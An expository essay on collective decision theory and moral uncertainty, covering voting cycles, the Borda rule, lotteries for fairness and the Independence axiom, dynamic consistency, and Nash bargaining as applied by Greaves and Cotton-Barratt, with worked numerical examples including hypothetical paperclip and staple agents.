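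- a sure C to a 2/5 chance of A and a 3/5 chance of D;
- that lottery to a 3/5 chance of B and a 2/5 chance of D;
- that lottery to a sure C.

Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people seem to compare lotteries like this. But they also show that for VNM-rational members, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment remain incompatible even without transitivity, unless each member divides the options into two classes, good and bad. In that case the majority always prefers the option that more members approve of. If the group ranks lotteries by the expected number of approvals, it is VNM-rational.

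Applying pairwise utilitarianism to other VNM-rational members can select a lottery when every member would prefer another available option. Suppose three members rank four options A-B-D-C, B-C-D-A and C-A-D-B, and each has utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for her first to last choices. A, B and C form a cycle, and each of them beats D by two votes to one. The rule therefore gives A, B and C an equal chance and never selects D. Each member's expected utility from this lottery is about 0.63, but her utility from D is 0.8.

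### Voting among moral theories

Ignoring how strongly the members feel is easier to defend if they only rank the options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, think some moral theories do only this. On Kant's theory, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. Someone unsure which of these theories is true can't average the values they give her options, because they give only rankings. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that she treat the theories as voters, each with a weight equal to her credence in it, the probability she assigns to its being true.

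In one of their cases, a manager has to hire one of three applicants. He has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them A-B-C, 30% in one that ranks them B-C-A, and 40% in one that ranks them C-A-B. A beats B with 70% of his credence, B beats C with 60% and C beats A with 70%, so majority voting produces a cycle.

They propose that the manager use the Borda rule instead. Each theory gives an applicant one point for every applicant it ranks below him, and the manager weights these points by his credence in the theory and adds them up. A scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0, B scores 0.9 and C scores 1.1, so the manager hires C.

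The Borda rule ranks the options by their scores, so it can't produce a cycle within a single menu. But if A withdraws, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.4, so the manager hires B. His choice between B and C depends on whether A has applied. On a menu of two, the Borda rule is the same as majority voting, so the preferences we infer from his choices between pairs form the same cycle as before.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider scoring each option against every conceivable option rather than only those on the menu. An option's score would then be the same whatever else was available, which would remove the cycle and the menu dependence. But nobody could work out such scores, and they tentatively prefer to accept menu dependence. They doubt that money pumps are a serious threat, and they note that the usual complaint against the Borda rule, that voters can gain by misreporting their rankings,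 doesn't apply to theories. This second reply is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the manager's choice between B and C should depend on A.

They prefer the Borda rule to methods that choose the winner of every pairwise vote, when there is one, mainly because under those methods more credence in a theory can lead to an option that the theory ranks lower. One such method picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In their example, a military commander has four options and some credence in five theories, and this method selects D. She then hears new arguments for the fifth theory, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects B, although the fifth theory ranks D above B. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that such cases exist for every method that always chooses the winner of every pairwise vote when there is one. They don't exist for the Borda rule, because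 extra credence in a theory can never move an option below another that the theory ranks lower.

However, the Borda rule's recommendation can depend on how we count options. Suppose a runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories, and the Borda rule implies that she should flick the switch. But if the switch can go left or right with the same effect, and she counts these as two options, the rule implies that she should do nothing. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond by giving each option a size, so that the two ways of flicking the switch share the size of the original option.

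The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that there may be no natural way to assign these sizes, and that the Borda rule treats each step in a ranking as equally large even though the theories don't specify this. He prefers to choose from what voting theorists call the uncovered set. One option covers another if it beats that option and does at least as well against all the others, and the uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. None of the three applicants covers another, so this rule allows the manager to hire any of them.

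Gustafsson also argues, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that over a series of decisions, methods that avoid comparing values between theories, including the Borda rule, can recommend choices that together are worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the chooser has any credence in. For example, suppose she has equal credence in three theories and faces three yes-or-no decisions. Each time, yes is better by 1 on two of the theories and worse by 3 on the other, which is a different theory each time. The Borda rule recommends yes every time, but saying yes every time is worse by 1 on all three theories than saying no every time. Three people with these preferences could trade votes and agree to say no every time.

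## Flipping a coin for something that cannot be shared

Condorcet's three voters might draw lots because every option has a majority against it. Two people with equal claims to the same thing have a simpler reason to draw lots, because they can't both have it and a coin toss gives each a chance. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) used this case to object to Harsanyi's premise that the group is VNM-rational.

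Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally badly and have waited equally long. The hospital thinks giving the kidney to Ann is just as good as giving it to Ben, but it would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, say someone might be indifferent to the toss because exactly one person gets the good either way. But they think many people would prefer the toss because it gives both a fair chance.

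Let A be the outcome in which Ann gets the kidney, B the outcome in which Ben gets it, and F the fair toss, ½A + ½B.

1. The hospital prefers the toss to either outcome, so F ≻ A and F ≻ B.
2. Take F ≻ A and mix both sides half and half with F. By Independence, F ≻ ½A + ½F.
3. Take F ≻ B and mix both sides half and half with A. The right side becomes ½B + ½A, which is F, so ½A + ½F ≻ F.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other. The hospital should reject line 3, since it ranks a 75% chance for Ann above a fair toss. The hospital preferred F to B because F gave Ann a chance. Once we mix in a 50% chance of A, Ann has a chance with either F or B, so that reason no longer applies.

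The hospital can keep the other three axioms. Epstein and Segal replace Independence with two other conditions on lotteries that the group finds equally good. Under the first, which is weaker than Independence, a mixture with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as the same mixture with the probabilities swapped, and likewise for any other split. Under the second, which conflicts with Independence, an even toss between the two lotteries is better than either if some member prefers one lottery and another member prefers the other. Given continuity and a strong Pareto principle, a group meets both conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a function that is quadratic in its members' expected utilities, increases with each of them, and favours mixtures.

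One function that fits the hospital's preferences is the product of the two patients' expected utilities. If the kidney is worth 1 to each, and Ann gets it with probability p, the product is p(1 − p). This is 0 if either patient is certain to get the kidney, 0.22 if the chances are 1/3 and 2/3, and 0.25 for a fair toss. With three members, the product is no longer quadratic and can break the first condition. If one lottery gives them expected utilities of 4, 1 and 1, and another gives them 1, 2 and 2, both products are 4. But when the two lotteries are mixed, the product is 5.56 if the first has probability 1/3 and 5.33 if it has probability 2/3.

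The hospital departs further from expected utility than people do in the Allais paradox. *On The Independence Axiom*, which defends the usual Allais choices, lists several theories that weaken the axiom. One keeps betweenness, the requirement that a mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as either of them. The hospital violates that too. Another, rank-dependent utility, adjusts each outcome's weight according to its rank, but the weights still add to one, so no lottery scores higher than its best outcome. Someone can therefore find the Allais choices sensible and still think the hospital is wrong to prefer the toss.

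In an example from a comment on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, six people want one slice of pie, and the fair procedure is to roll a die. But if one of them likes pie more than the others do, rolling the die produces less total utility on average than giving her the slice. With two people who value the slice at 3 and 1, giving it to the first yields 3, while a fair toss yields 2 on average. The fair toss is still best under the product rule, because 3p(1 − p) is also largest when p is ½.

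### Paperclips and staples

A group can need a lottery even when none of its members cares about fairness. The paperclip agent and the staple agent from earlier each have a 30% chance of winning a fight, and each will refuse any deal that gives it a lower chance of success. An agreement that ensures one of them succeeds therefore has to give paperclips a probability between 30% and 70%.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, had already described a version in which one AI succeeds only if it converts at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and the other only if it converts at least 60% into staples. Splitting the universe in half would satisfy neither. They could build a new AI that maximises the sum of their utilities and give it everything they own. But if the new AI had a 95% chance of success with paperclips and a 94% chance with staples, it would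 always pursue paperclips. The AI that wanted staples would refuse to merge if it knew this.

The refusal depends on what the two know when they decide. If neither can tell yet which item will be easier to make, each may think it has an even chance of being the one the new AI favours, just as it would with a coin flip. Both can then agree to build an ordinary VNM agent.

One commenter on the post about Harsanyi's theorem objects to the requirement that nobody end up worse off, since it protects a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave and would be worse off if the slave were freed. The reply in the thread is that the requirement is a condition for bargaining rather than altruism, so anyone who can stop a project has to gain from it, whatever we think of his aims. Gaining on average, given what he knows now, isn't enough, because if he can find out more about how the joint agent will decide,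 he can agree provisionally, study its design, and try to shut it down if he learns that he would lose.

### A couple choosing a city

Randomising is not the only way to break Independence. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who rejects the axiom, gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Here are some numbers that fit his description:

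| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

If they rank options by the product of their expected utilities, they prefer Boston to Atlanta. Now Bob hears about a job in California, and they think he has an 80% chance of getting it. They will go to California if he does, but they have to decide where to go if he doesn't.

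| If there is no offer | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.492 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.430 |

The couple now prefer Atlanta. Both plans contain the same 80% chance of California, so Independence requires the couple to rank the plans in the same order as Atlanta and Boston alone.

The preference reverses because the product rule depends on proportional changes in utility. When only Atlanta and Boston are available, moving from Boston to Atlanta doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's to a third. When California is likely, the same change raises Alice's expected utility by 20% and lowers Bob's by less than 5%. Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants, so it seems fair to let Alice have her choice if the job falls through. With these numbers, the couple switch to Atlanta as soon as the chance of an offer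 exceeds 1/9.

A weighted sum can't reproduce this pattern. It ranks Boston above Atlanta only if Alice's utility gets less than 2/7 of the total weight, and with those weights it also ranks Boston above Atlanta as the fallback.

Some readers of Garrabrant's example reply that Bob should compensate Alice instead. If the two could transfer utility one to one, they would do best to choose the plan with the largest total and divide it. Atlanta's total is 1.1 and Boston's is 0.8. When each plan also includes the chance of California, the totals are 1.42 and 1.36. They would choose Atlanta either way, so the reversal would disappear. Garrabrant answers that he deliberately picked a decision so large that nothing Bob could offer would make up for it.

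### Keeping to the plan

Does the couple's reversal amount to a mistake? The strongest reason to think so comes from a result that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. *On The Independence Axiom* presents it as resting on two conditions:

- Dynamic consistency: the group later does what it planned to do.
- Consequentialism: at each point, the group's choice depends only on what can still happen. (The moral theory of the same name is a different matter.)

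Suppose a group prefers Boston to Atlanta when those are its only options. If California becomes unavailable, consequentialism requires the group to choose as though California had never been possible, so it chooses Boston. Dynamic consistency requires it to have planned that choice, so it must have preferred the plan with Boston as the fallback. The argument works for any two options, any third option and any probability, so the group satisfies Independence.

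Alice and Bob violate Independence, so they have to give up at least one of the conditions. If they give up dynamic consistency, a dealer can exploit them. Suppose Boston is their initial fallback and each change of plan lowers both their utilities by 0.01. They switch the fallback to Atlanta because this raises the product from 0.430 to 0.478, even after the loss. If the offer doesn't come, they switch back to Boston, which raises the product from 0.089 to 0.134. They end up in Boston with utilities of 0.48 and 0.28, when they could have had 0.50 and 0.30 by doing nothing. If the offer does come, they go where they would have gone anyway, but each has lost 0.01.

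Diamond's hospital has a worse problem if it reconsiders after the toss, because it has no natural place to stop. Suppose Ann wins. The hospital can now give her the kidney or toss again, and it prefers tossing a coin to giving her the kidney, so it would toss again. The economist Mark Machina told a similar story about a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The loser asks for another toss, arguing that the mother prefers tossing to giving the winner the treat. The mother replies that the loser has already had a chance.

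The mother's answer gives up consequentialism. So does McClennen's reply to the money pump, which is that an agent can keep to the plan she chose at the start. He called this resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute Alice and Bob would go to Atlanta if the job fell through, and they would turn down the dealer's second offer. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that Hammond's two conditions are sufficient for Independence, but that an agent can avoid the money pump with dynamic consistency alone.

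The couple could instead predict that they will change their minds and plan around it, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. They know that if they don't get California, they will go to Boston, so paying to make Atlanta the fallback would be a waste. They keep their money and settle for the plan that scores 0.430. This protects them from being money-pumped, but they have to give up the plan they rank first.

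Critics raise a related objection to ex-ante prioritarianism, which gives priority to people with worse prospects by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to each person's expected utility before adding up the results. The product rule is one example when utilities are positive, since ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms. An ex-ante prioritarian group prefers whatever improves everyone's expectations in any single choice, but critics argue that a series of such choices can make everyone's expectations worse, which violates what they call sequential ex-ante Pareto.

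For example, suppose the hospital can exchange the kidney, before or after the toss, for a treatment worth 0.3 to each patient. Before the toss, both patients would rather have an even chance of the kidney, which is worth 0.5 to each. But once Ann has won, the utilities are 1 and 0. Their square roots add up to 1, and those for the treatment add up to 1.10, so the hospital makes the exchange. It does the same if Ben wins. Each patient's expectation therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.3. This can happen with any strictly concave function, because its values add up to more for two people at 0.5 than for one at 1 and one at 0, and still do if both people are slightly below 0.5.

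A resolute hospital gives the kidney to the winner and avoids the loss. So these arguments count against groups that reconsider, and a group can answer them if it can hold its members to the original plan. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the debate about dynamic consistency has mostly concerned attitudes to risk and ambiguity, although similar considerations apply to fairness. A person who abandons her plan is solely responsible for doing so, whereas in a group, Bob can ask to reopen the question without being inconsistent, because he can have preferred Boston throughout.

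*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) questions whether a bad result over time shows that anything is wrong with the preferences. It argues that the case for Independence fails whether an agent's attitudes to gambles are among her ends or gambles matter to her only because of the outcomes they may lead to. If the hospital values a fair chance for its own sake, we can't show that it failed by its own standards just from who ended up with the kidney. That reply suits Diamond's hospital better than the paperclip and staple agents, who value chances only for the sake of paperclips and staples.

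It is harder to say when a resolute group's plan begins. If Alice and Bob had talked a year earlier, when the chance of a job in California was 5%, they would have chosen Boston as the fallback, by 0.168 to 0.141. Two couples with the same preferences and options can therefore end up in different cities because one couple talked sooner. Garrabrant imagines that the couple never compared Atlanta with Boston until the offer had been made and withdrawn. They might still go to Atlanta because that is what they would have planned, but what they would have planned depends on when we imagine them planning.

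The hospital faces the same question. If Ann has the better claim only because she happened to fall ill first, favouring her arguably already amounts to choosing by chance. Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that giving artificial lotteries a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal discuss his arguments at length and still defend the preference for randomising.

As long as the couple keep to their plan, their behaviour is hard to tell from that of a VNM-rational agent. Near that plan, a small gain to either of them raises the product in inverse proportion to that person's expected utility. They therefore act as if Alice's and Bob's utilities had weights in the ratio 1/0.60 to 1/0.82, or 58% and 42%. With those weights, California scores 0.71, Atlanta 0.62 and Boston 0.42, so a VNM agent with the same weights would also go to California if it could and to Atlanta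 otherwise. The violation of Independence appears only when we ask what the couple would have planned at other odds, because they would then have used other weights.

### Putting the toss into the outcome

Broome's advice to include the context in an option's description applies to the hospital too. Ben losing a fair toss is a different outcome from Ben never having a chance. Suppose getting the kidney is worth 1, losing a toss is worth 0, and missing out without a toss is worth −0.1, because being passed over is a harm in itself. The patients' utilities then add up to 1 if the hospital tosses a coin and to 0.9 if it doesn't. So the hospital can prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility, and even follow Harsanyi.

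This works if Ben minds being passed over. If he doesn't, the hospital has to value fairness independently of the patients' preferences, which conflicts with Pareto indifference. Suppose a corrupt official will pick one of the two patients, and each patient thinks both are equally likely to be picked. Neither patient cares whether the official or a coin decides, but the hospital prefers the coin.

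The theorem itself also poses a difficulty, because it requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes. If "Ann gets the kidney by a fair toss" is an outcome, the hospital has to rank a lottery that gives this outcome with certainty, even though a toss that Ann was certain to win wouldn't have been fair.

Redescription works less well for the couple. One proposal is to let their utilities depend on whether Bob got the job offer, so that "Boston without an offer" can be worse than "Atlanta without an offer" even though Boston is better than Atlanta when no job is in question. But without an offer, the couple choose Boston if the chance of one was 5% and Atlanta if it was 80%. To fit both choices, the outcomes would also have to include the odds, as in "Boston after an 80% chance of California fell through". As with menus, each outcome would then belong to only one set of odds, so no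 choice could violate Independence.

Broome saw this danger, and allowed us to distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Anyone who redescribes the outcomes must then argue that the difference between them matters. For the hospital, the argument is a good one, since people do care about having had a chance. It fails for the paperclip agent, which values a universe full of paperclips at exactly 1 and a universe full of staples at 0, even if a fair coin toss decided between them.

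### Tossing first and building the agent afterwards

For agents like these, the remaining way to keep VNM-rationality is to toss the coin before the group agent exists. In one version, the two agents hand over their power, toss a coin that both trust, and then build a new agent that pursues the winner's goal. More generally, members can reach any Pareto-optimal set of expected utilities they agree on by choosing at random between VNM agents, each of which maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities.

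The order of the steps matters because both agents give up their power before the toss, so the loser has no power left to resist the result. The procedure therefore provides the commitment that resolute choice requires. A married couple has to find that commitment in some other way.

The new agent doesn't have to ignore the loser either. If paperclips win the toss, the two can give paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples a weight of 0.4. The agent will still fill the universe with paperclips when it has to choose one or the other. But if it later discovers a way to raise the loser's utility while lowering the winner's by less than two thirds as much, it will do so.

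The objection, as before, is that this agent only carries out what the coin decided and doesn't embody the pair's joint preferences. A commenter asks what "joint preferences" means. The simplest definition is based on choices between two options. If the pair is offered either the toss or certain paperclips, it can agree only on the toss, and the same is true for certain staples. But once paperclips have won, the new agent refuses a second toss, because it expects less from the toss than from going ahead with paperclips. The agent is VNM-rational, but its preferences differ from those of the pair that built it.

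Whether this matters depends on what the group needs. For a single irreversible decision, the pair may be content with the lottery they wanted and have no further use for joint preferences. A group that must keep making decisions could toss once, at the start, and use the result as a fixed order of priority. Epstein and Segal mention in another context that a draft lottery disrupts the plans people make before the draw, unless the state holds it at birth. A state that did so could follow the list mechanically for decades without ever preferring a new lottery to drafting the next person on it, although everyone near the top would have eighteen years to campaign for another draw.

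## Nash bargaining

When Alice and Bob ranked cities by the product of their expected utilities, the result depended on where each person's utility scale had its zero. They preferred Boston to Atlanta by 0.15 to 0.10. If we add 1 to all of Bob's utilities, his preferences stay the same, but Atlanta now beats Boston by 1.10 to 0.65. A product rule therefore needs a zero point that isn't arbitrary. In 1950, John Nash proposed measuring each person's gains relative to what he or she would get if the bargaining broke down.

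The utilities that the members would get without an agreement make up the disagreement point, d = (d₁, …, dₘ). From the options that leave nobody below this point, the Nash solution picks the one with the largest product of gains,

(u₁(x) − d₁) × … × (uₘ(x) − dₘ).

Adding 1 to Bob's utilities also adds 1 to his disagreement utility, so his gains don't change. Multiplying his utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same option still has the largest product. The members can therefore use the rule without knowing how one person's utility compares with another's.

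In the Nash solution, a bargainer's share rises with what he would get without an agreement. Suppose two people can share £100 if they agree how to divide it, and each values money in proportion to the amount. If neither would get anything without an agreement, each gets £50. If the first would get £40 without one and the second still nothing, the first gets £70, the x that maximises (x − 40)(100 − x).

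Nash derived the rule from four axioms:

- Efficiency. The group never passes up an option that is better for one member and no worse for the others.
- Symmetry. If the members' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance. Changing the zero or the unit of a member's utility doesn't change the group's choice.
- Contraction consistency. Nash requires this only between menus with the same disagreement point.

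The proof for two members starts by rescaling their utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the option with the largest product is (1, 1). No available option has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1) that gave it a small enough probability would have a larger product, and the members can always mix options by lottery. So the menu lies inside the triangle of points whose utilities are non-negative and add up to at most 2. The triangle is symmetric between the members, so symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) from it. By contraction consistency, the group also chooses (1, 1) from the original menu.

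Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory acts as a bargainer, and her credence in it, pᵢ, becomes an exponent:

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × … × (uₘ(x) − dₘ)^pₘ.

If she splits a theory into two identical copies and divides her credence between them, the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent, so her choice stays the same. Under the simpler rule of following whichever theory she finds most likely, splitting that theory can change her choice, because another theory may then be the most likely.

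### A fixed disagreement point

Whatever maximises the weighted product also maximises its logarithm,

p₁ log(u₁(x) − d₁) + … + pₘ log(uₘ(x) − dₘ).

If the disagreement point is the same on every menu, this one function accounts for all the group's choices and gives a complete and transitive ranking of the lotteries that every member prefers to disagreement. A small change in a lottery's probabilities changes the sum only slightly, so the ranking is also continuous, and independence is the only VNM axiom it violates.

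With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the function ranks x and y from the first section, worth (1, 2) and (2, 1), as equally good. Independence then requires a coin flip between them to be just as good as either, but the function ranks the flip higher.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same numbers for a person with equal credence in two moral theories. One act gives (2, 1) for certain, and another gives (2, 1) or (1, 2) depending on the toss of a fair coin. If she averages the theories' values, the acts tie at 1.5. The Nash solution favours the second act because its expected value is 1.5 on both theories, while the first is worth 2 on one theory and 1 on the other. The logarithm makes her averse to risk about which theory is true but not about the coin, since each theory's utility function already determines how to treat ordinary gambles.

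Some people find this kind of caution attractive. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, James has a fixed sum to give to charity. On one theory, a poverty charity does far more good with each pound, and on another, an animal charity does. Each extra pound given to a charity does as much good as the last. If James weights the theories' values by his credences, he should give everything to one charity, unless both have exactly the same expected value per pound. But many people in his position want to split the money.

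The Nash solution tells him to split it. Let each theory's disagreement utility be the value it sees in giving everything to the wrong charity, and measure its gain as a fraction of the most it could gain. If James gives a share λ to the poverty charity, the gains are λ and 1 − λ, and he maximises

p log λ + (1 − p) log(1 − λ),

where p is his credence in the first theory. The slope is p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ), which is zero when λ = p. With 60% credence in the first theory, he gives the poverty charity 60% of the money.

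But a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to the poverty charity and a 40% chance of giving everything to the animal charity has the same expected value as the split on each theory, so the rule is indifferent between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to draw lots. In her slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves adds that people are also drawn to splitting when they are unsure only about the facts, where the Nash solution gives them no reason to split. Both points suggest that the rule reaches James's answer for the wrong reason. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops a different bargaining approach that starts from dividing resources in proportion to credence.

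Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that any rule that really differs from weighting values by credence must violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory. They therefore don't treat the Nash solution's violation of Independence as an objection in itself, because that would assume that weighting by credence is right.

### A disagreement point that moves

When two people bargain over a price, the disagreement point is what each would have if they walked away, and we can often find out what that is. Moral theories have no equivalent of walking away, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that we simply have to pick a disagreement point that makes the rule give good advice. It could be the value each theory assigns to the worst option on the menu. It could also be each theory's expected value if the person picked a theory at random, with her credences as the probabilities, and did what it recommended.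 Or it could be the value of some default, such as doing nothing, that doesn't depend on the other options.

The first two suggestions make the disagreement point depend on the menu, so the group no longer has a single ranking. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories and can choose A, worth (1, 0); B, worth (0.7, 0.7); C, worth (0, 1); or any lottery over them. The disagreement point is the worst each theory could get.

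| Menu | Disagreement point | Choice | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and lotteries over them | (0, 0) | B | (0.7, 0.7) |
| A, B and lotteries over them | (0.7, 0) | Coin flip between A and B | (0.85, 0.35) |

On the first menu, B has a product of 0.49. If probability shifts from B to A, the second theory loses 0.7 for every 0.3 that the first gains, so the product falls. Shifting probability from B to C also lowers the product, with the two theories' roles reversed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that B wins for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7.

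Removing C raises the first theory's worst outcome from 0 to 0.7. B now gives the first theory no gain, and A gives the second none, so the product of their gains is zero for both options. The best lottery is an even one between A and B, by the same calculation that split James's donation. B was the best option on the larger menu and is still available, so choosing the lottery violates contraction consistency. If the bargainers were people, the first would give something up to have C removed, even though nobody was going to choose it.

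Using the random pick as the disagreement point gives the same result. With C available, the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.5) and B wins. Without C, the second theory's favourite is B, so the disagreement point is a coin flip between A and B, worth (0.85, 0.35), and no lottery over A and B is better for both theories. Fixing the disagreement point at (0, 0) prevents the switch, because B's product is 0.49 and the coin flip's is 0.30.

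Is the switch unreasonable? R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that a bargainer's aspirations may depend on the best he could get, and if so, losing C might fairly weaken the second theory's claim. This defence doesn't help when the extra option is one that nobody wants. Abdullah, who runs a grant programme, is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans. He has four applications:

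| | All species matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that Abdullah should choose among the first three options as though the fourth, the rat experiments, were unavailable. Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories and again sets the disagreement point at the worst outcome for each. Without the rat experiments, the disagreement point is (10, 0). Eradicating the disease gives gains over that point whose product is 5 × 9 = 45, and no other option or lottery does better. With the rat experiments available, the disagreement point is (−50, 0). The product is now 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash, so Abdullah hands out cash. The first theory still prefers eradication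 to cash by five points, but five points are now a small fraction of its gain from either option.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that another available option or lottery dominates. The rat experiments then have no effect, and Abdullah eradicates the disease either way. But nothing dominates C in the earlier example, so removing C still changes the choice from B to the coin flip.

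Greaves also describes a case in which the rule gives almost no guidance. Suppose a person has a tiny credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. The gain for that theory is zero whatever she does, so the product is always zero and every option ties. A bargainer with nothing at stake would leave the negotiation, but she still has some credence in the theory. If she averages the theories' values instead, this theory adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect their ranking.

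Even two people with a clear fallback have some choice about the point from which they measure outcomes. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) says that Nash's axioms give different answers depending on whether the bargainers think in terms of gains over no agreement or sacrifices from an ideal outcome.

### Jenny's two decisions

The most serious problem Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find concerns someone who makes more than one decision. Jenny has to either kill one person or let two die. She also has to give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She has 50% credence in utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense theory. Under utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and spending the money on extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. Under the common-sense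 theory, killing is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian value and the second is the common-sense value.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Suppose Jenny makes the decisions one at a time, using the worst that each theory could get in each decision. Each decision has two options, and the theories prefer different ones, so under the rule she tosses a fair coin each time. Every cell of the table then has a probability of a quarter. The utilitarian values average (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0, and the common-sense values also average 0.

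If Jenny takes the decisions together, she has four options. We can leave out the one worth (−9, −9), since it is worse than (9, 9) on both theories. Among the other three, the worst result for each theory is −10. Reducing extinction risk and letting two die is worth (9, 9), so each theory gains 19 over its worst result, and the product of the gains is 361. The other two options each give one theory a gain of 20 and the other nothing, so their products are 0. No lottery over the options has a higher product than 361, so Nash bargaining selects (9, 9), which both theories prefer to the two coin tosses.

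The gain comes from a trade in which utilitarianism concedes on the killing, which matters little to it, and common sense concedes on the money. Each separate bargain starts from the worst outcomes of that decision alone, so neither theory can exchange a concession in one for a concession in the other. The people who said yes three times in the section on voting missed the same kind of trade.

Jenny could avoid the loss by bargaining once over every decision she will ever make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that nobody can do this in practice, and that no way of dividing a life into smaller problems is privileged. A usable rule should lead to roughly the same choices under many divisions.

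They say that expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted sum of the values the theories give an option, has no problem quite like this one, as long as the theories agree that the issues are separate. This is true if the scales for comparing the theories stay fixed. In the table, reducing extinction risk is better by 19 on one theory and worse by 1 on the other, and so is letting two die, so Jenny chooses the same way whether she decides the issues separately or together.

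But we may not know how to compare the theories' units. If Jenny instead rescales each theory's values to run from 0 to 1, separately for each decision, both decisions are ties. She is then free to kill one person and help the homeless, which is worth (−9, −9), whereas the coin tosses gave her (0, 0) on average.

### High stakes and small credences

If Jenny bargains over all her options together, the outcome follows each theory on the issue that is most important according to that theory. But with only two options, the Nash solution usually doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Greaves considers a person with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than not eating it, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Under the Nash solution, this person should eat meat with a probability of 90%. The probability would be the same if eating meat were only slightly wrong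 according to the theory that forbids it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider the opposite worry, which they call fanaticism, that a theory with very little credence might determine the choice because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. In their example, Heiyau is almost certain that insects can't suffer, but there are about 10¹⁹ of them, so she devotes almost all her time and money to helping them. If her credence that they suffer is 1%, and the disagreement point sets each theory's utility at the lowest it could be, then under the Nash solution she lives her ordinary life with a probability of 99%, however many insects there are.

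A different disagreement point can make the Nash solution fanatical too. Let a₁ be Heiyau's ordinary life, which the first theory prefers, and a₂ a life devoted to insects. The rule selects a₂ outright exactly when

p₂/p₁ > (u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂))/(u₁(a₂) − d₁) × (u₂(a₂) − d₂)/(u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁)).

Suppose each theory gives 1 to the life it prefers and 0 to the other, and disagreement is worth −200 to the first theory and 0 to the second. The left side is then 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the right side is 1/200 × 1 = 0.005. The left side is larger, so Heiyau has to devote her life to insects even though she is 99% sure that this is pointless. Disagreement is so bad according to the first theory that it has almost no bargaining power, despite Heiyau's 99% credence in it.

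In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, the one that rescales the theories by how widely their values are spread. Their main reasons were Jenny's two decisions and the lottery that James's rule treats as equal to splitting his donation. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better. The later view seems right, since rescaling avoids Jenny's problem only if it is done across all her decisions at once.

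### Looking for a rational bargain

Economists often use the Nash solution to describe how firms and unions settle wages, or how hospitals and insurers settle prices. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) asks what a bargaining rule should look like if the group must treat risk as a VNM-rational person does. He calls a bargaining rule rational if its choices are the most preferred options under some VNM preference. If a rule selects several options from a menu, the group finds them equally good.

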